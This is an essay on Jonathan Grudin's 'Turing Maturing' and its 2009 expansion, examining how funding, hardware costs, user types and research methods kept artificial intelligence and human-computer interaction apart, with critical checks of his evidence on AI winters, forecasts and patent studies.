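# Jonathan Grudin's "Turing Maturing" and the separation of AI from human-computer interaction

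## The 2006 essay and its expansion in 2009

Jonathan Grudin's "Turing Maturing: The Separation of Artificial Intelligence and Human-Computer Interaction" is an essay on the history of computing. It appeared in September 2006 in *Interactions* (volume 13, number 5, pages 54 to 57), a magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that tries to make machines do things that require intelligence in people. Human-computer interaction (HCI) is the study and design of how people use computers. Grudin, then a researcher at Microsoft, wanted to know why the two fields had so little to do with each other.

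AI and HCI had good reasons to be close. Grudin pointed out in *AI and HCI* (2009), a longer treatment of the same question, that both deal with computing and intelligent behaviour. Researchers in both fields also regard Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who wrote early AI programs and studied human thinking, as founding figures. Grudin explained the separation by saying that AI researchers focused on distant possibilities and relied largely on government funding, while the HCI researchers he had in mind focused on products near wide use and relied on industry funding. These differences led to different priorities, methods and standards of assessment. The title "Turing Maturing" refers to Alan Turing, the British mathematician who in 1949 expected computers to compete with the human intellect one day.

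### The fields and the terms

Grudin writes mostly about CHI, the branch of HCI that grew up around SIGCHI, the ACM's special interest group on computer-human interaction, which formed in 1982 and has held an annual conference since 1983. Other HCI research takes place in human factors and ergonomics (fitting equipment to the people who operate it), management information systems, and information science. Grudin chose CHI because its researchers often work in the same computer science departments as AI researchers and teach in the same curricula, so distance would not explain any lack of contact between the two groups.

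On his account, CHI differs from the older branches in its focus on discretionary use, the use of a computer by people who choose to use it. *Three Faces of Human–Computer Interaction* (Grudin, 2005) illustrates the older, non-discretionary kind of use with assembly-line workers, whom a factory hires to run a given system, and pilots, who fly the plane they are given. An employer can train such people to cope with an awkward design, but people who are free to walk away from a product often will, so its designers have to worry about first impressions. In the notes to his publication list, Grudin recalls that he had been trying to understand the gap between CHI and human factors, and came to feel that discretion, or the lack of it, was at its heart. He had therefore explained one division between neighbouring fields by who their users were before he turned to AI.

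An AI winter is a period when funding and interest in AI fall after unmet promises, and an AI summer is a period when both are high. Grudin counts two long winters, one from the mid-1970s to the early 1980s and another that began around 1990, as well as a short lull about 1960.

### Grudin and the Timelines column

Grudin had worked in both AI and HCI. According to the career summary on his website, he earned a degree in mathematics and physics at Reed College in 1972 and a master's in mathematics the following year, then worked as a programmer at Wang Laboratories, a computer maker. He spent 1976 to 1979 in psychology and AI laboratories at Stanford and MIT. In 1981 he received a doctorate in cognitive psychology from the University of California, San Diego, where his adviser was Don Norman, who published in both AI and HCI. During a postdoctoral stay in Cambridge, England, Grudin joined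 one of the first HCI research groups, and after that he called himself an HCI person.

He still kept ending up among AI researchers. He went back to Wang as a software engineer, and in 1986 moved to MCC, an American industrial research consortium that leaned strongly toward AI, where he led a team until 1989. He then held professorships at Aarhus and Irvine, and worked at Microsoft from 1998 until he retired in 2022. Grudin says he worked in AI groups at Wang, MIT, MCC and Microsoft and alongside AI faculty at the two universities. The separation between the fields puzzled him, which led him to write the essay. His testimony carries some weight because he had watched the two groups work near each other for thirty years, but he is also an interested party, since he had been on one side of the competition for money and students that he describes.

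Grudin's historical writing began as a sideline. *Three Faces* led to an invited article in *Interactions* in January 2006, which led to a regular history column, Timelines. Grudin edited the column until 2013. He wrote the early pieces himself, but other people wrote most of them. He describes the March 2006 column, on computer graphics, as a test of whether he could say something new about a field he was not in. Judging by the titles in his archive, the column then covered office automation and information systems in May, the lost parent body of the ACM in July, and AI in September. "Turing Maturing" therefore belongs to a series of short pieces in which Grudin took a field close to HCI and asked what had separated the two.

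### What the essay argued

The wording of the 2006 essay discussed here comes from an extract in *About AI and HCI*, a November 2006 blog post by Nicolas Nova, a reader with a background in cognitive science. The rest of the argument comes from the 2009 article unless another source is named.

In the extract, Grudin writes that AI's focus on future possibilities "has relied heavily on government funding", while CHI, which focuses on applications that are or could be in widespread use, has drawn its support mainly from industry. He says this results in "different priorities, methods, and assessment criteria". The 2009 article uses almost the same words but attributes these differences to the fields' goals. AI researchers set out to build a rival to human intelligence, and CHI researchers set out to improve applications as they came near to general use. The article discusses funding a paragraph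 later, then the price of the machines, and then the two fields' direct competition for resources. Its abstract attributes the differences to the time scale of the work and the expense of the hardware.

Whether funding or research aims came first affects what the explanation predicts. If funding came first, researchers shaped their aims to suit their funders, and a change of funder should bring AI and human-computer interaction together. If the aims came first, researchers relied on government money because only the government was patient enough to fund such a long project, and a change of funder would do little as long as AI researchers still wanted to build a rival mind. Grudin does not rank the causes. He probably thought of them as acting together, which is sensible for a historian but makes the explanation harder to test.

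Grudin rejects the simpler explanation that the fields stayed apart because of their different origins, AI's in mathematics and engineering and HCI's in psychology. He argues that half a century was long enough for a hybrid to appear if nothing had pushed them apart. This part of his argument is weak because he offers no comparison with other pairs of fields that did merge over such a span, and CHI, the branch he is writing about, was only 27 years old in 2009.

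### The "Usable AI" special issue

Between the 2006 essay and the 2009 article, Grudin began working with people who wanted to close the gap between AI and human-computer interaction. He was one of five people who proposed a workshop on that gap for the 2008 CHI conference in Florence (Spaulding, Jameson and colleagues, 2008, *Usable Artificial Intelligence*). Their practical aim was to make AI systems easier to use. Discussion continued by wiki and telephone for about a year afterwards and led to a special issue of *AI Magazine*, which is published by the main American AI society. The issue, *Vol. 30 No. 4* (2010), is dated Winter 2009 and went online on 3 January 2010. Grudin's article is on pages 48 to 57.

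*Introduction to the Special Issue on “Usable AI”* (Jameson, Spaulding and Yorke-Smith, 2009) describes two ways in which AI researchers avoid thinking about users. They can improve a type of algorithm already used in usable products, such as recommendation or machine translation, and measure progress on accepted metrics. Or they can invent an algorithm that seems to make a new kind of interaction possible and leave the interface to HCI specialists. The editors grant that the first approach has been immensely useful, but the second tends to fail late. In their example, an algorithm for scheduling personal activities may turn out, once real people try it, to rest on false assumptions about how they plan their days or how far they want to understand and second-guess the system. Interface designers cannot fix this problem because it lies in the algorithm itself.

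They call this a "monocular" view, and they think HCI people have one of their own, focusing on the interaction and making assumptions about the technology. The "binocular" alternative is to search both design spaces at once, since a combination of algorithm and interface may work well even when each half looks poorly motivated on its own. Three general articles and seven case studies apply the idea, including one on why systems that learn a procedure from a user's demonstration fail. Grudin's piece is the only one that Jameson and colleagues list as a historical overview. Its purpose in the issue was to explain how the two monocular views had lasted so long.

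### From four pages to ten

The 2009 version also had different readers. The 2006 essay appeared in *Interactions*, whose HCI readers already knew what CHI was. For AI readers, Grudin specified which conference and journals he meant and which branches of HCI he was leaving out. He also told them that exaggerated forecasts, which some prominent AI researchers defend as a way to attract students and funding, may look like unfair competition to colleagues in nearby fields and may eventually lead sponsors to withdraw.

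Grudin calls the later article an elaboration of the earlier one, and their closing lines support this. Both say that machine learning (software that improves from data) contributes to interaction design "often by focusing on specific user behaviors", and both end with the next generation of researchers and system builders. The differences are small but tend in the same direction. One concerns the Intelligent User Interfaces conference (IUI), which the ACM's HCI and AI groups jointly sponsor.

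| Point in the closing lines | 2006, as quoted by Nova | 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| What lets machine learning help | "appropriately modest goals" | falling costs |
| What working AI applications do for HCI | require acceptable interfaces | supply research topics and create demand for better interfaces |
| Researchers in both camps | few contribute to both CHI and IUI, fewer still to CHI and the main AI venues | no matching sentence |
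| Who uses AI techniques | HCI researchers | "more" HCI researchers |
| Shared understanding | "may be indispensable" | "indispensable" |

The most interesting change is in the first row. In 2006 the condition was restraint by AI researchers, but in 2009 it was the falling price of computing, which doesn't depend on their restraint. Grudin had not dropped the older condition entirely. Elsewhere in the 2009 article he credits AI researchers with "somewhat scaled-down ambitions" and says good prospects depend on keeping hyperbole out of research. But he had become more confident, and called greater interaction between the fields "all but inevitable".

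It is harder to say how much had changed in three years. As evidence of change, Grudin first cites the Usable AI events of 2008 and 2009, a forthcoming ACM journal on interactive intelligent systems, and the growing use of machine learning in HCI papers. The first two came largely from one circle of people. Grudin had helped to propose the 2008 workshop, and Jameson, who edited the special issue, was also a founding co-editor of the journal. They show that some people were working hard to bring the fields together, but not that the fields were coming together. The growing use of machine learning is better evidence, though Grudin gives no count of the papers.

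According to Nova's summary, the 2006 essay already went through the stages of AI's history. The 2009 version runs from the 1950s to the 2000s and includes a chart showing the funding climate and public mood in AI alongside three high points for HCI. It also has an annotated list of sixteen works that bridged the fields between the 1970s and 2004, which Grudin offers as proof that researchers could overcome the forces he describes. Near the end, he worries about where the two fields would meet, because conferences had become so selective that they no longer built communities, and many HCI researchers were leaving computer science departments for schools of information.

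Grudin seems to have dropped one point from the 2006 essay when he expanded it. Spaulding, Gajos and colleagues (2009), who organised a follow-up meeting at CHI 2009, cite "Turing Maturing" in *Usable Intelligent Interactive Systems* for the observation that making a predictable system usable is hard enough, and that it is harder still when the system learns, changes over time or acts on its own initiative. They use this to explain why the two fields distrust each other. In their account, HCI people see interfaces that engineers built without much understanding of perception or preference, and AI people see a community that confuses consistency with never changing anything. Grudin's 2009 article has no such passage. Jameson covered the subject in a separate article in the special issue, on the usability side effects of intelligent processing, while Grudin wrote only about institutions.

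### A social history

Grudin acknowledges the limits of this approach. Unlike science, he writes, "history is more about adopting a perspective" than about being right or wrong, and adopting a perspective means choosing what to include and leave out. He describes the article as a social history of the forces that acted on people who might have worked across the two fields, not a conceptual history of how usable AI developed. Readers will learn more about who paid for research and where it was published than about whether one field's ideas were useful to the other.

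The caveat is fair about which events to include, since that is a matter of perspective, but it does not cover factual claims such as when a budget fell or a laboratory opened, which make up a good part of Grudin's case. He also divides the story by the good and bad years of AI, which tends to make HCI look like something that happened in the gaps. He was there for much of this history himself. When he later wrote a book on the history of HCI, *From Tool to Partner* (2017), he wrote a blog post about the difficulty of giving an objective account of a time one has lived through.

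## Replacing people or assisting them

Grudin starts his explanation with what AI researchers were trying to build. People who expect to build a machine that rivals human intelligence within a few years have little reason to study how users cope with a text editor in the meantime.

Grudin traces the ambition to Turing. In June 1949 *The Times* of London printed Turing's opinion that a computer might take up any kind of mental work that people do, and in time compete with them "on equal terms". Turing did not rule out sonnets, though he thought another machine would better appreciate a sonnet written by a machine. Grudin calls the source a letter, but Turing's biographers generally describe it as an interview with a reporter, and the wording does sound spoken. An offhand remark to a newspaper is weaker evidence of a research programme than a letter, but later researchers wrote much the same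 thing and predicted when it would happen.

| Forecast, as Grudin reports it | Year made | Expected by |
|---|---|---|
| Newell and Simon: a computer as world chess champion | 1957 | 1967 |
| Simon: machines that can do any work a man can do | 1960 | 1980 |
| I. J. Good, who broke codes with Turing: an "ultraintelligent machine" that designs better machines | 1965 | 2000, "more probable than not" |
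| Marvin Minsky of MIT: the general intelligence of an average person | 1970 | 1973 to 1978 |
| Other leading AI researchers: a "Renaissance machine" | 1970 | 1985 |
| Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec, in separate books: ultraintelligence | 1999 | about 2029 to 2039 |

Every predicted date up to 2000 passed without the machine being built. A computer beat the world chess champion thirty years later than predicted, when IBM's Deep Blue defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997. Minsky's forecast comes from a journalist's article in *Life* magazine, so the wording may not be exactly his. It describes a machine that could "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics" and would then educate itself to genius level within months. Grudin read the article as a student and found it reassuring, because the Cold War frightened people, political leaders seemed unable to end it, and such a machine seemed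 to offer a way out.

The accuracy of the forecasts matters less to the separation of the two fields than how soon researchers expected an intelligent machine. A researcher who expected one in five hundred years would have had plenty of time to work on screens and keyboards.

### Intelligence as the following of rules

Grudin attributes the short timelines to the founders' training. Turing, Minsky, Good and John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", all began as mathematicians, and many early AI researchers were logicians. Much of mathematics consists of applying a few rules repeatedly to a few axioms. Chess and checkers also involve applying a few rules repeatedly, and researchers favoured these games along with theorem proving. As a first step to ultraintelligence, Good proposed a machine that could play chess with the back-row pieces shuffled.

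Someone who thinks intelligence is the accurate application of clear rules to symbols will see computers as nearly intelligent already, since they do that tirelessly, and will expect AI to succeed soon. If machines will soon converse and improve themselves, work on screen layouts, command names and early graphical interfaces seems pointless, because the machines will solve any remaining problems of interaction. Grudin adds that this reasoning assumes intelligent machines would care about interacting with humans.

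McCarthy's recollection supports part of this. He wrote that the founders "weren't considering human behavior except as a clue" to effective ways of doing tasks, and that they created AI as a branch of computer science, "not as a branch of psychology". He made an exception for Newell and Simon, who studied people. But Grudin counts them as sharing the assumption, because they predicted in 1957 that within ten years most psychological theories would take the form of computer programs or statements about programs.

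But McCarthy's statement is about where AI researchers looked for ideas, not how they treated users. An engineer can build a system with no psychology in it and still test it on people. Grudin needs the expectation of early success to connect the two. He also contrasts the logician, to whom ambiguity "suggests error, not intelligence", with the HCI researcher, who holds that no set of formal rules will produce a good interface of any complexity and that designers have to test interfaces on people early and often.

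Not all of AI's founders favored formal logic. Terry Winograd wrote SHRDLU, a well-known program that conversed in English about toy blocks, at MIT between 1968 and 1970, and later moved to HCI. In *An Interview with Terry A. Winograd* (Vendelø, 2002), he recalled that McCarthy liked formal logic and Minsky did not. Minsky's laboratory at MIT had "a hacking approach": people built things to see what they did, and the most respected members were virtuoso programmers. At Carnegie, Newell and Simon's theories drove the work. Edward Feigenbaum, at Stanford, wanted practical and commercial applications and did not care much how deep the theory was.

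This weakens Grudin's first step less than it might seem to. Winograd also attributed to Minsky a basic faith that human intelligence is similar in nature to the programs AI researchers write, and that faith is enough to make success look near, with or without logic. The MIT programmers tried things out early and often, but on the machine rather than on users, and they dismissed the study of how people think as a waste of effort. Grudin reports that business and Robert McNamara's Pentagon also had an unbounded faith in rationality in the 1960s, so the founders' mathematical training may have reflected a wider mood rather than caused the error.

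Grudin gives the least evidence for the last step in his argument, that AI researchers dismissed interface research because they expected AI to succeed. He quotes no AI researcher of the 1960s who called such work pointless. His evidence is better for the 1980s, when AI researchers and the press regularly announced that speech and language would soon be the main way of communicating with computers. He recalls that MCC, the research consortium where he worked, turned down some HCI projects because they did not promise a tenfold gain in productivity.

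### Negroponte's argument and Grudin's reply

AI researchers also had a safety argument for making machines understand people. Nicholas Negroponte of MIT argued in 1970 that a machine must understand speech to understand the context in which it operates. He concluded that computers without this ability would be dangerous and unreliable, and funding for language research followed. His worry is reasonable, because a rule that works in one situation can do harm in another, and a machine that cannot tell the situations apart will apply it in both.

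Grudin calls Negroponte's argument compelling but replies that computers are not dangerous "as long as they remain tools controlled by people who understand ...". Negroponte had assumed that the machine would act alone. If a person who understands the context directs the machine, it doesn't have to understand the context itself.

The reply holds only if the person is present when it matters, can see what the machine is doing, has the time and authority to correct it, and judges well when to overrule it. A writer using a text editor easily meets these conditions, but they become harder to meet as the machine takes on more of the judgement. Constantinides and Quercia (2025), in *AI, Jobs, and the Automation Trap*, describe an experiment by Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues in which AI diagnostic tools were at least as accurate as nearly two-thirds of the radiologists, yet did not improve the radiologists'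 diagnoses. Although the doctors understood the medical context, they often overrode the tool when it was confident, and relied on it when it was uncertain and their own assessment was better.

So Grudin was right that Negroponte's conclusion does not follow, and Grudin's alternative was the practical one for the computers of 1970. It is less convincing as a general rule. He later described a partnership in which software also acts "with autonomy" (*Human-Computer Integration*, 2017), which is hard to reconcile with computers remaining tools.

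### Symbiosis and augmentation

J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist who would soon direct much of the American government's spending on AI, had already made a case for working on interaction. His 1960 essay "Man-Computer Symbiosis" cited an Air Force study's estimate that intelligent machines might be twenty years away. That would leave perhaps five years to develop a close working partnership between people and computers, and fifteen years to use it. He added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500", but that those years should be the most creative and exciting in human history.

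Grudin calls this "breathtaking uncertainty", but it hardly affects Licklider's argument. The partnership is worthwhile if the intelligent machine takes longer than five years, and more worthwhile the longer it takes, so Licklider does not have to show that AI will fail or even be slow. Under Minsky's forecast of three to eight years, the same five years of development would leave at most three years of use and possibly none. Two researchers could therefore agree about the final goal but disagree about whether interfaces deserved any effort, because they expected intelligent machines at different times. The early predictions could have kept AI researchers away from HCI in this way.

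Douglas Engelbart, an engineer who prototyped elements of the graphical interface long before they reached the market, described his aim as "augmenting human intellect." His purpose was to make people more capable, so he did not need a timetable like Licklider's, in which the partnership between people and computers was temporary. The phrase heads the passage on Engelbart in *A Moving Target*, a handbook chapter by Grudin (2012).

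People now often contrast automation, in which a machine does a task in a person's place, with augmentation, in which a machine extends what a person can do while the person still directs the work. Grudin's 2009 article does not contrast the two terms. It comes closest when it describes AI researchers "whose primary interest had been augmenting human tool use" and who began to take part in CHI in the 1980s. One of them, Gerhard Fischer, published work on "critics", programs that inspect a programmer's code and suggest improvements but leave the programmer to write it. Such work was AI by any standard of the time, so the two fields did not divide exactly according to whether they aimed to replace people or assist them.

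### Winograd's division and Lieberman's spectrum

Winograd (2006), in *Shifting viewpoints*, published the same year as "Turing Maturing", gives this overlap more weight. He grants that people have often described AI and HCI as holding opposed views of how humans and computers should interact, but he finds a deeper contrast within both communities, between a "rationalistic" and a "design" orientation. A blog essay on his career, *Terry Winograd's Shift from AI to HCI* (2011), explains that the rationalistic approach tries to model people as cognitive machines, while the design approach focuses on how people interact with their environment.

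The same essay explains why Winograd had lost confidence in the rationalistic approach by 1991. Programmers cannot anticipate every combination of events in a domain of realistic size, and symbols become ambiguous out of context. AI programs are therefore dependable only in simplified domains, and medicine, law and engineering are not simple. Winograd objects here to the idea of intelligence that Grudin attributes to the founders, but he does not confine that idea to AI.

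HCI also had rationalists. One of its best-known early methods, which the AI founder Newell helped develop, breaks a user's task into goals and operations to predict how efficiently a person can do it with a given interface. Winograd's division would probably place this work closer to early AI than to the design side of HCI. This is a problem for Grudin, because if both fields contained both orientations, a disagreement about the nature of intelligence cannot by itself explain why they stayed apart, and more of the explanation has to come from money, machines and institutions.

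Henry Lieberman, an MIT researcher who published in both fields, rejected the sharp split. He argued in *User Interface Goals, AI Opportunities* (2009), published in the same special issue as Grudin's article, that the two fields' goals are compatible and that designs lie on a spectrum. Designs at one end give the user simplicity, control and predictability. Adding knowledge, inference and autonomy moves a design toward the other end, where the program is more convenient and can handle more complexity. The best place on the spectrum depends on the task and the user's willingness to take risks, and it can change as the user comes to trust the program.

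Ben Shneiderman, a leading HCI researcher, had argued in 1989 that AI makes interfaces less predictable and so less usable. Lieberman replied that ordinary software was already no longer fully predictable, since few people can say where Microsoft Word will put a picture they insert. He thought reasonable behaviour was a better test for complex programs. He also pointed out that AI and conventional interfaces can make up for each other's weaknesses. A program that predicts what the user wants can fall back on menus and direct commands when the prediction is uncertain, and a conventional interface can use AI to spare the user long chains of repetitive clicks. Several projects that added prediction to an interface confused their users at first, but became much more usable after the developers added feedback and explanations.

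All this is persuasive about software that people use. But Lieberman's spectrum has a user at both ends, so it does not cover a system that an employer buys to replace the people doing a job.

### Automation in AI patents

Constantinides and Quercia believe that most AI inventors are working toward such systems. Writing for an HCI audience, they say that automation dominates augmentation in AI patents. They report analysing 24,758 AI-related patents, but give no percentage for either category. Their evidence comes from two earlier papers, neither of which sorted patents by whether they replace people or assist them.

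The larger one, Septiandri, Constantinides and Quercia (2023), *The Potential Impact of AI Innovations on U.S. Occupations*, used software to compare the text of 24,758 patents filed between 2015 and 2022 with 17,879 descriptions of tasks in American jobs. The researchers counted a task as affected by AI if its similarity to the closest patent was above the 90th percentile. An occupation's score is the share of its tasks that are affected, and cardiovascular technologists had the highest, with 16 of 25. However, similar wording does not show whether an invention would do the task or help with it. For example, the closest match for one of the orthodontists' tasks was a patent for "therapy planning support".

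The abstract lists neurologists, software engineers and air traffic controllers among the occupations that AI augments rather than replaces. The journal version, *The potential impact of AI innovations on US occupations*, adds a separate measure of augmentation and again finds occupations that AI is likely to assist rather than replace, such as hearing aid specialists. Neither version concludes that automation dominates.

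That conclusion rests mainly on the smaller paper. Kim, Constantinides and colleagues (2025), in *The Potential Impact of Disruptive AI Innovations on U.S. Occupations*, took 3,237 of the patents and scored each by how later patents cited it:

D = (a − b) / (a + b + c)

Here a is the number of later patents that cite only the given patent, b the number that cite both it and its references, and c the number that cite only the references. The researchers called the top quarter "disruptive", because later inventors turned away from earlier work, and the bottom quarter "consolidating". They compared the tasks matched to each group with what random assignment would produce and expressed the difference as a z-score. A z-score above about 2 is unlikely to be due to chance.

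| Task characteristic | Consolidating patents | Disruptive patents |
|---|---|---|
| Physical or mental | physical, 6.7 | mental, 3.8 |
| Predictable or unpredictable | predictable, 6.6 | unpredictable, 1.2 |
| Individual or collaborative | individual, 4.8 | individual, 1.8 |

Constantinides and Quercia treat a patent's match with predictable, solitary tasks as a sign of automation. This interpretation is plausible for consolidating patents, which show a strong pattern, but the tilt toward individual work among disruptive patents could be due to chance. Solitary work is also a poor sign of replacement, since a programmer working alone with Fischer's critic is getting help from it. The patents date from 2015 to 2019, and Kim and colleagues did not test whether the effects on tasks led to job losses.

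Constantinides and Quercia give four reasons for the dominance they report: augmentation is hard to do well, HCI research has little influence on industry, inventors mostly value efficiency and control, and cutting labour costs pays quickly. To support the second, they cite a finding that patents had cited 13.4% of papers from SIGCHI-sponsored venues, compared with 25% in fields such as computer vision. Those figures come from a 2023 paper by Cao, Lu and colleagues. *Breaking Out of the Ivory Tower* concludes nearly the opposite, that HCI research has more impact on patents than AI research does and about as much as computer vision.

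The point about labour costs is more interesting for Grudin's account. An employer may want to replace people to cut the wage bill, which has nothing to do with building a machine that rivals the human mind, and the savings come soon. Constantinides and Quercia concede that the line between automation and augmentation is "blurry", since automating one part of a job can free a person for the rest. But if they are even partly right about the incentives, short-term commercial funding does not necessarily draw AI researchers closer to users, although the contrast between government-funded AI and industry-funded HCI might suggest that it does.

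## How funding, hardware and users kept the fields apart

Grudin's practical explanation covers who paid for the research, what machines it needed, who would use the results, and how researchers tested them. These factors overlap, since a sponsor who pays for a ten-million-dollar machine is unlikely to ask how well a beginner could use it.

### Sponsors

AI's growth "has depended largely on public investments", according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999). In the United States most of that money came from the Pentagon, chiefly from its research agency ARPA, later renamed DARPA. Thomas Haigh, a historian of computing, wrote in a 2023 Communications of the ACM column, *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, that ARPA backed well-connected groups without requiring formal competitive review or specific deliverables. Grudin's 2012 handbook chapter adds that the military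 bought the early machines regardless of cost and judged projects only by technical success. Researchers funded this way did not need a product or a customer, so their grants gave them no reason to consult HCI colleagues.

Companies had a commercial interest in human-computer interaction. Half of the 58 papers at the first CHI conference in 1983 came from eight laboratories, several of them corporate, and psychologists working in industry dominated the programme. John Thomas of IBM told Grudin that the company had feared its market would be limited to people who could program complex systems, so it looked for ways to let nonprogrammers do the same work.

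The division between government-funded AI and industry-funded HCI had exceptions on both sides. ARPA funded Douglas Engelbart's work on interactive computing, then installed his system and found it too hard to use, which contributed to his loss of funding. A government agency could therefore care a good deal about usability when its own staff were the users. The division also describes the 1960s and 1970s much better than the 1980s. In 1985, about 150 American companies invested an estimated $2 billion in AI, roughly five times what DARPA's main AI programme spent in its peak year.

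### Hardware

Around 1960, the most capable research computers cost about $10 million each in 2012 dollars. Prices then fell steadily, but Grudin points out that AI and HCI researchers benefited in different ways. AI programs needed a lot of processing power, so AI researchers got the same high level of computing for less money. HCI researchers, who worked on machines that many people could afford, got more computing for the same low price. Both groups gained from each new generation of hardware, but they would work on the same machines only when ordinary computers could run AI programs, which is why Grudin expected convergence by 2009.

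Computer graphics is a useful check on this argument because graphics researchers also needed expensive machines but were not trying to build a rival to the human mind. CHI ignored much of their work too. Researchers had built graphical interfaces since the early 1960s, but CHI took them up only after Apple's Macintosh succeeded in the mid-1980s, and even the Macintosh sold poorly until Apple quadrupled its memory. This suggests that price alone could keep a technology out of CHI.

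Some AI work did reach CHI in the late 1980s, including papers on adaptive interfaces and advice-giving programs. According to Grudin, this work came from laboratories such as Xerox PARC and MCC, which gave everyone an expensive workstation.

### Users and methods

Governments wanted usable AI because they were its main customers as well as its main sponsors. For example, the government was the primary customer for Intellect, a program that let people question a database in ordinary English. But few people chose to use such products; most used them because their employers assigned them. A pilot with both hands occupied may have no better option than a mediocre speech interface, whereas an office worker can go back to the keyboard. The American and British governments paid for research on how to make speech systems and expert systems (programs that apply rules taken from human specialists)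 easier to operate. That research went to human factors specialists, who already studied trained operators, rather than to CHI, which was interested in discretionary use.

The choice of users also affected research methods. In a typical human factors study, researchers trained people on a system, ran a controlled experiment and used statistics to find small effects. Small effects matter in routine work. Saving one second on a transaction that clerks carry out a million times a year, for example, frees about 280 hours. CHI researchers who designed for first-time users watched a few people try a product and looked for large problems, such as those that made people give up.

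This explains the gap between AI and CHI only indirectly. It mainly separates CHI from human factors, and it matters to AI only because AI developers met human factors specialists when they had to think about users. Many of these specialists attended the first Intelligent User Interfaces conference in 1993. When the conference resumed in 1997, it moved toward AI but not toward CHI, even though SIGCHI co-sponsored it.

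The difference in method also appeared too late to explain why AI and CHI had little contact in 1983. CHI's founders included many experimental psychologists. In his own chapter, Grudin dates the move to quick, rough testing to the late 1980s, when graphical interfaces offered too many design choices for careful experiments to cover. The difference in method probably followed from the difference in users and made an existing division harder to overcome.

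### The claim that the fields competed

These forces would leave researchers in the two fields indifferent to each other, but Grudin says the fields also competed for money and talent: "When AI was ascendant, HCI languished; during AI 'winters,' HCI thrived." He says this pattern was no coincidence, and thinks HCI relied partly on resources that became available when AI failed.

But AI and HCI could have had opposite fortunes without competing. Evidence that a budget, a computer or a teaching post passed from AI to HCI would support the claim that they competed. Cheaper computers might instead have helped HCI and hurt AI independently. Or the dates might coincide by chance, which could easily happen with only three downturns to compare.

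Grudin's figures show large swings in AI funding. The dates in the last column matter because he adjusted old sums for inflation.

| Spending, as Grudin reports it | Amount | Dollars of |
|---|---|---|
| Project MAC at MIT, 1963 | $14 million | 2009 |
| Project MAC, late 1960s | over $20 million a year | 2009 |
| Europe's ESPRIT and Britain's Alvey programmes, from 1984 | over $200 million a year | 2012 |
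| 150 American companies, 1985 | about $2 billion | 2012 |
| DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative, 1988 | $400 million | 2009 |
| DARPA, total by the end of the 1980s | $2 billion | 2009 |

These numbers are rough. In his 2012 chapter, Grudin put Project MAC's initial funding at $13 million a year in 2012 dollars. This is lower than his earlier figure, although inflation should have made it higher.

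Project MAC also included work outside AI. The National Academies credit it with research on time-sharing, which lets several people use one computer at once. Grudin says time-sharing made interactive computing possible. Some of the money he counts as AI's good fortune therefore paid for the foundations of HCI.

### Sketchpad and the lull of 1960

Grudin's earliest case is Sketchpad, a program that let a person draw on a screen with a light pen. Ivan Sutherland wrote it on the TX-2 computer as a graduate student at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. According to Grudin, Sutherland benefited because early AI programs had disappointed people by 1960 and the laboratory's managers were looking for new uses for the TX-2 and its predecessor.

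Sutherland's account differs, and it suggests that the TX-2 was not idle. In *The TX-2 Computer and Sketchpad*, Sutherland (2012) recalled that computer time "seemed most available in the wee hours of the morning", so at least two days a week he got up for a slot from 3:00 to 6:00. He got permission by describing his project to Wesley Clark, the TX-2's designer.

The laboratory had not built the TX-2 for AI either. Sutherland told Computer Graphics World in *The Dawn of Something Special* that its purpose was to find out how to use transistors in large numbers. According to the laboratory's own journal, the designers also wanted to improve real-time interaction between people and computers. These are recollections from decades later, and managers may have had worries that Sutherland, as a student, never heard about. But Grudin offers no evidence that an AI project gave up the time Sutherland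 used, and unless one did, there was no transfer.

Grudin's account of how the lull ended also needs a correction. In the 2009 article, he credits the Soviet launch of Sputnik, which he dates to 1958. His 2012 chapter gives the correct date, October 1957, which is more than two years before the lull began. The launch could still explain the lull's end if the money arrived late, and it probably did, since Licklider took charge of ARPA's computing office only in 1962.

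### The cuts of the 1970s

Britain cut AI funding after a report by James Lighthill, an applied mathematician, for the Science Research Council. Lighthill submitted it in 1972 and the council published it in 1973. He approved of work on industrial automation and of computer studies of the brain, but not of the attempt to join them in a general science of machine intelligence. According to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025), he accepted AI as a tool for other scientific work but was far more dismissive of AI research for its own sake.

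The report was less independent than it looked. Drawing on Lighthill's papers, Agar (2020) shows in *What is science for?* that the council had given him a preliminary steer. Haigh goes further, saying the council wanted grounds for withdrawing money from one laboratory, Donald Michie's at Edinburgh. Grudin writes that British funding for AI "all but vanished" afterwards. Lighthill claimed in 1982 that his report had "greatly helped AI work at Edinburgh to flourish" while Michie moved to the sidelines. He was defending his own record, but at least some AI research at Edinburgh survived.

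In the United States, ARPA began a large programme on speech understanding in 1971 and ended it in 1975. Grudin attributes the American cuts to disappointment. Haigh adds a reason unrelated to AI's performance: in 1973 Congress, worried about military influence over universities during the Vietnam War, barred ARPA from funding work without a direct military purpose.

Meanwhile, new HCI laboratories formed at Xerox PARC, IBM, Digital Equipment Corporation, Bell Labs, the University of California, San Diego, and a Medical Research Council unit in Cambridge, England. Their formation is Grudin's best example of the two fields moving in opposite directions, but most of these laboratories belonged to companies and did not depend on ARPA's AI budget. Xerox had founded PARC in 1970, before the cuts. The Cambridge unit used British public money, but Grudin does not say that any of it came from Edinburgh.

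Grudin's 2012 chapter gives a better reason for the growth of HCI. Computers were becoming cheap enough to sell to people with no technical training, and IBM was preparing its personal computer. Cheap computers explain why companies hired psychologists but not why ARPA lost patience with speech recognition, so as far as money goes, it looks like a coincidence that the two happened around the same time.

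The downturn may also have reduced contact between the fields. In 1977 Terry Winograd, Don Norman and four colleagues published a study of natural language understanding that Grudin admires for identifying usability problems. They had started before the cuts, and the collaboration later dissolved. Grudin does not say why it ended, but he set out to explain why the fields lacked this kind of joint work.

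### Haigh's evidence that AI kept growing

Haigh denies that there was a general AI winter in the 1970s. He points out that SIGART, the ACM's special interest group on AI, had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by the middle of 1978. The ACM as a whole grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978, when one in eleven of its members belonged to SIGART. The phrase "artificial intelligence" also became steadily more common in English-language books during the 1970s, although its growth had stalled in the mid-1960s, which are usually considered a golden age for AI.

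Grudin attributes the mismatch to who wrote the history. ARPA's large contracts went to a few places, such as MIT and Stanford. People there felt the cuts most, and they later gave the keynote speeches and wrote the memoirs. Meanwhile, AI was spreading to many other universities.

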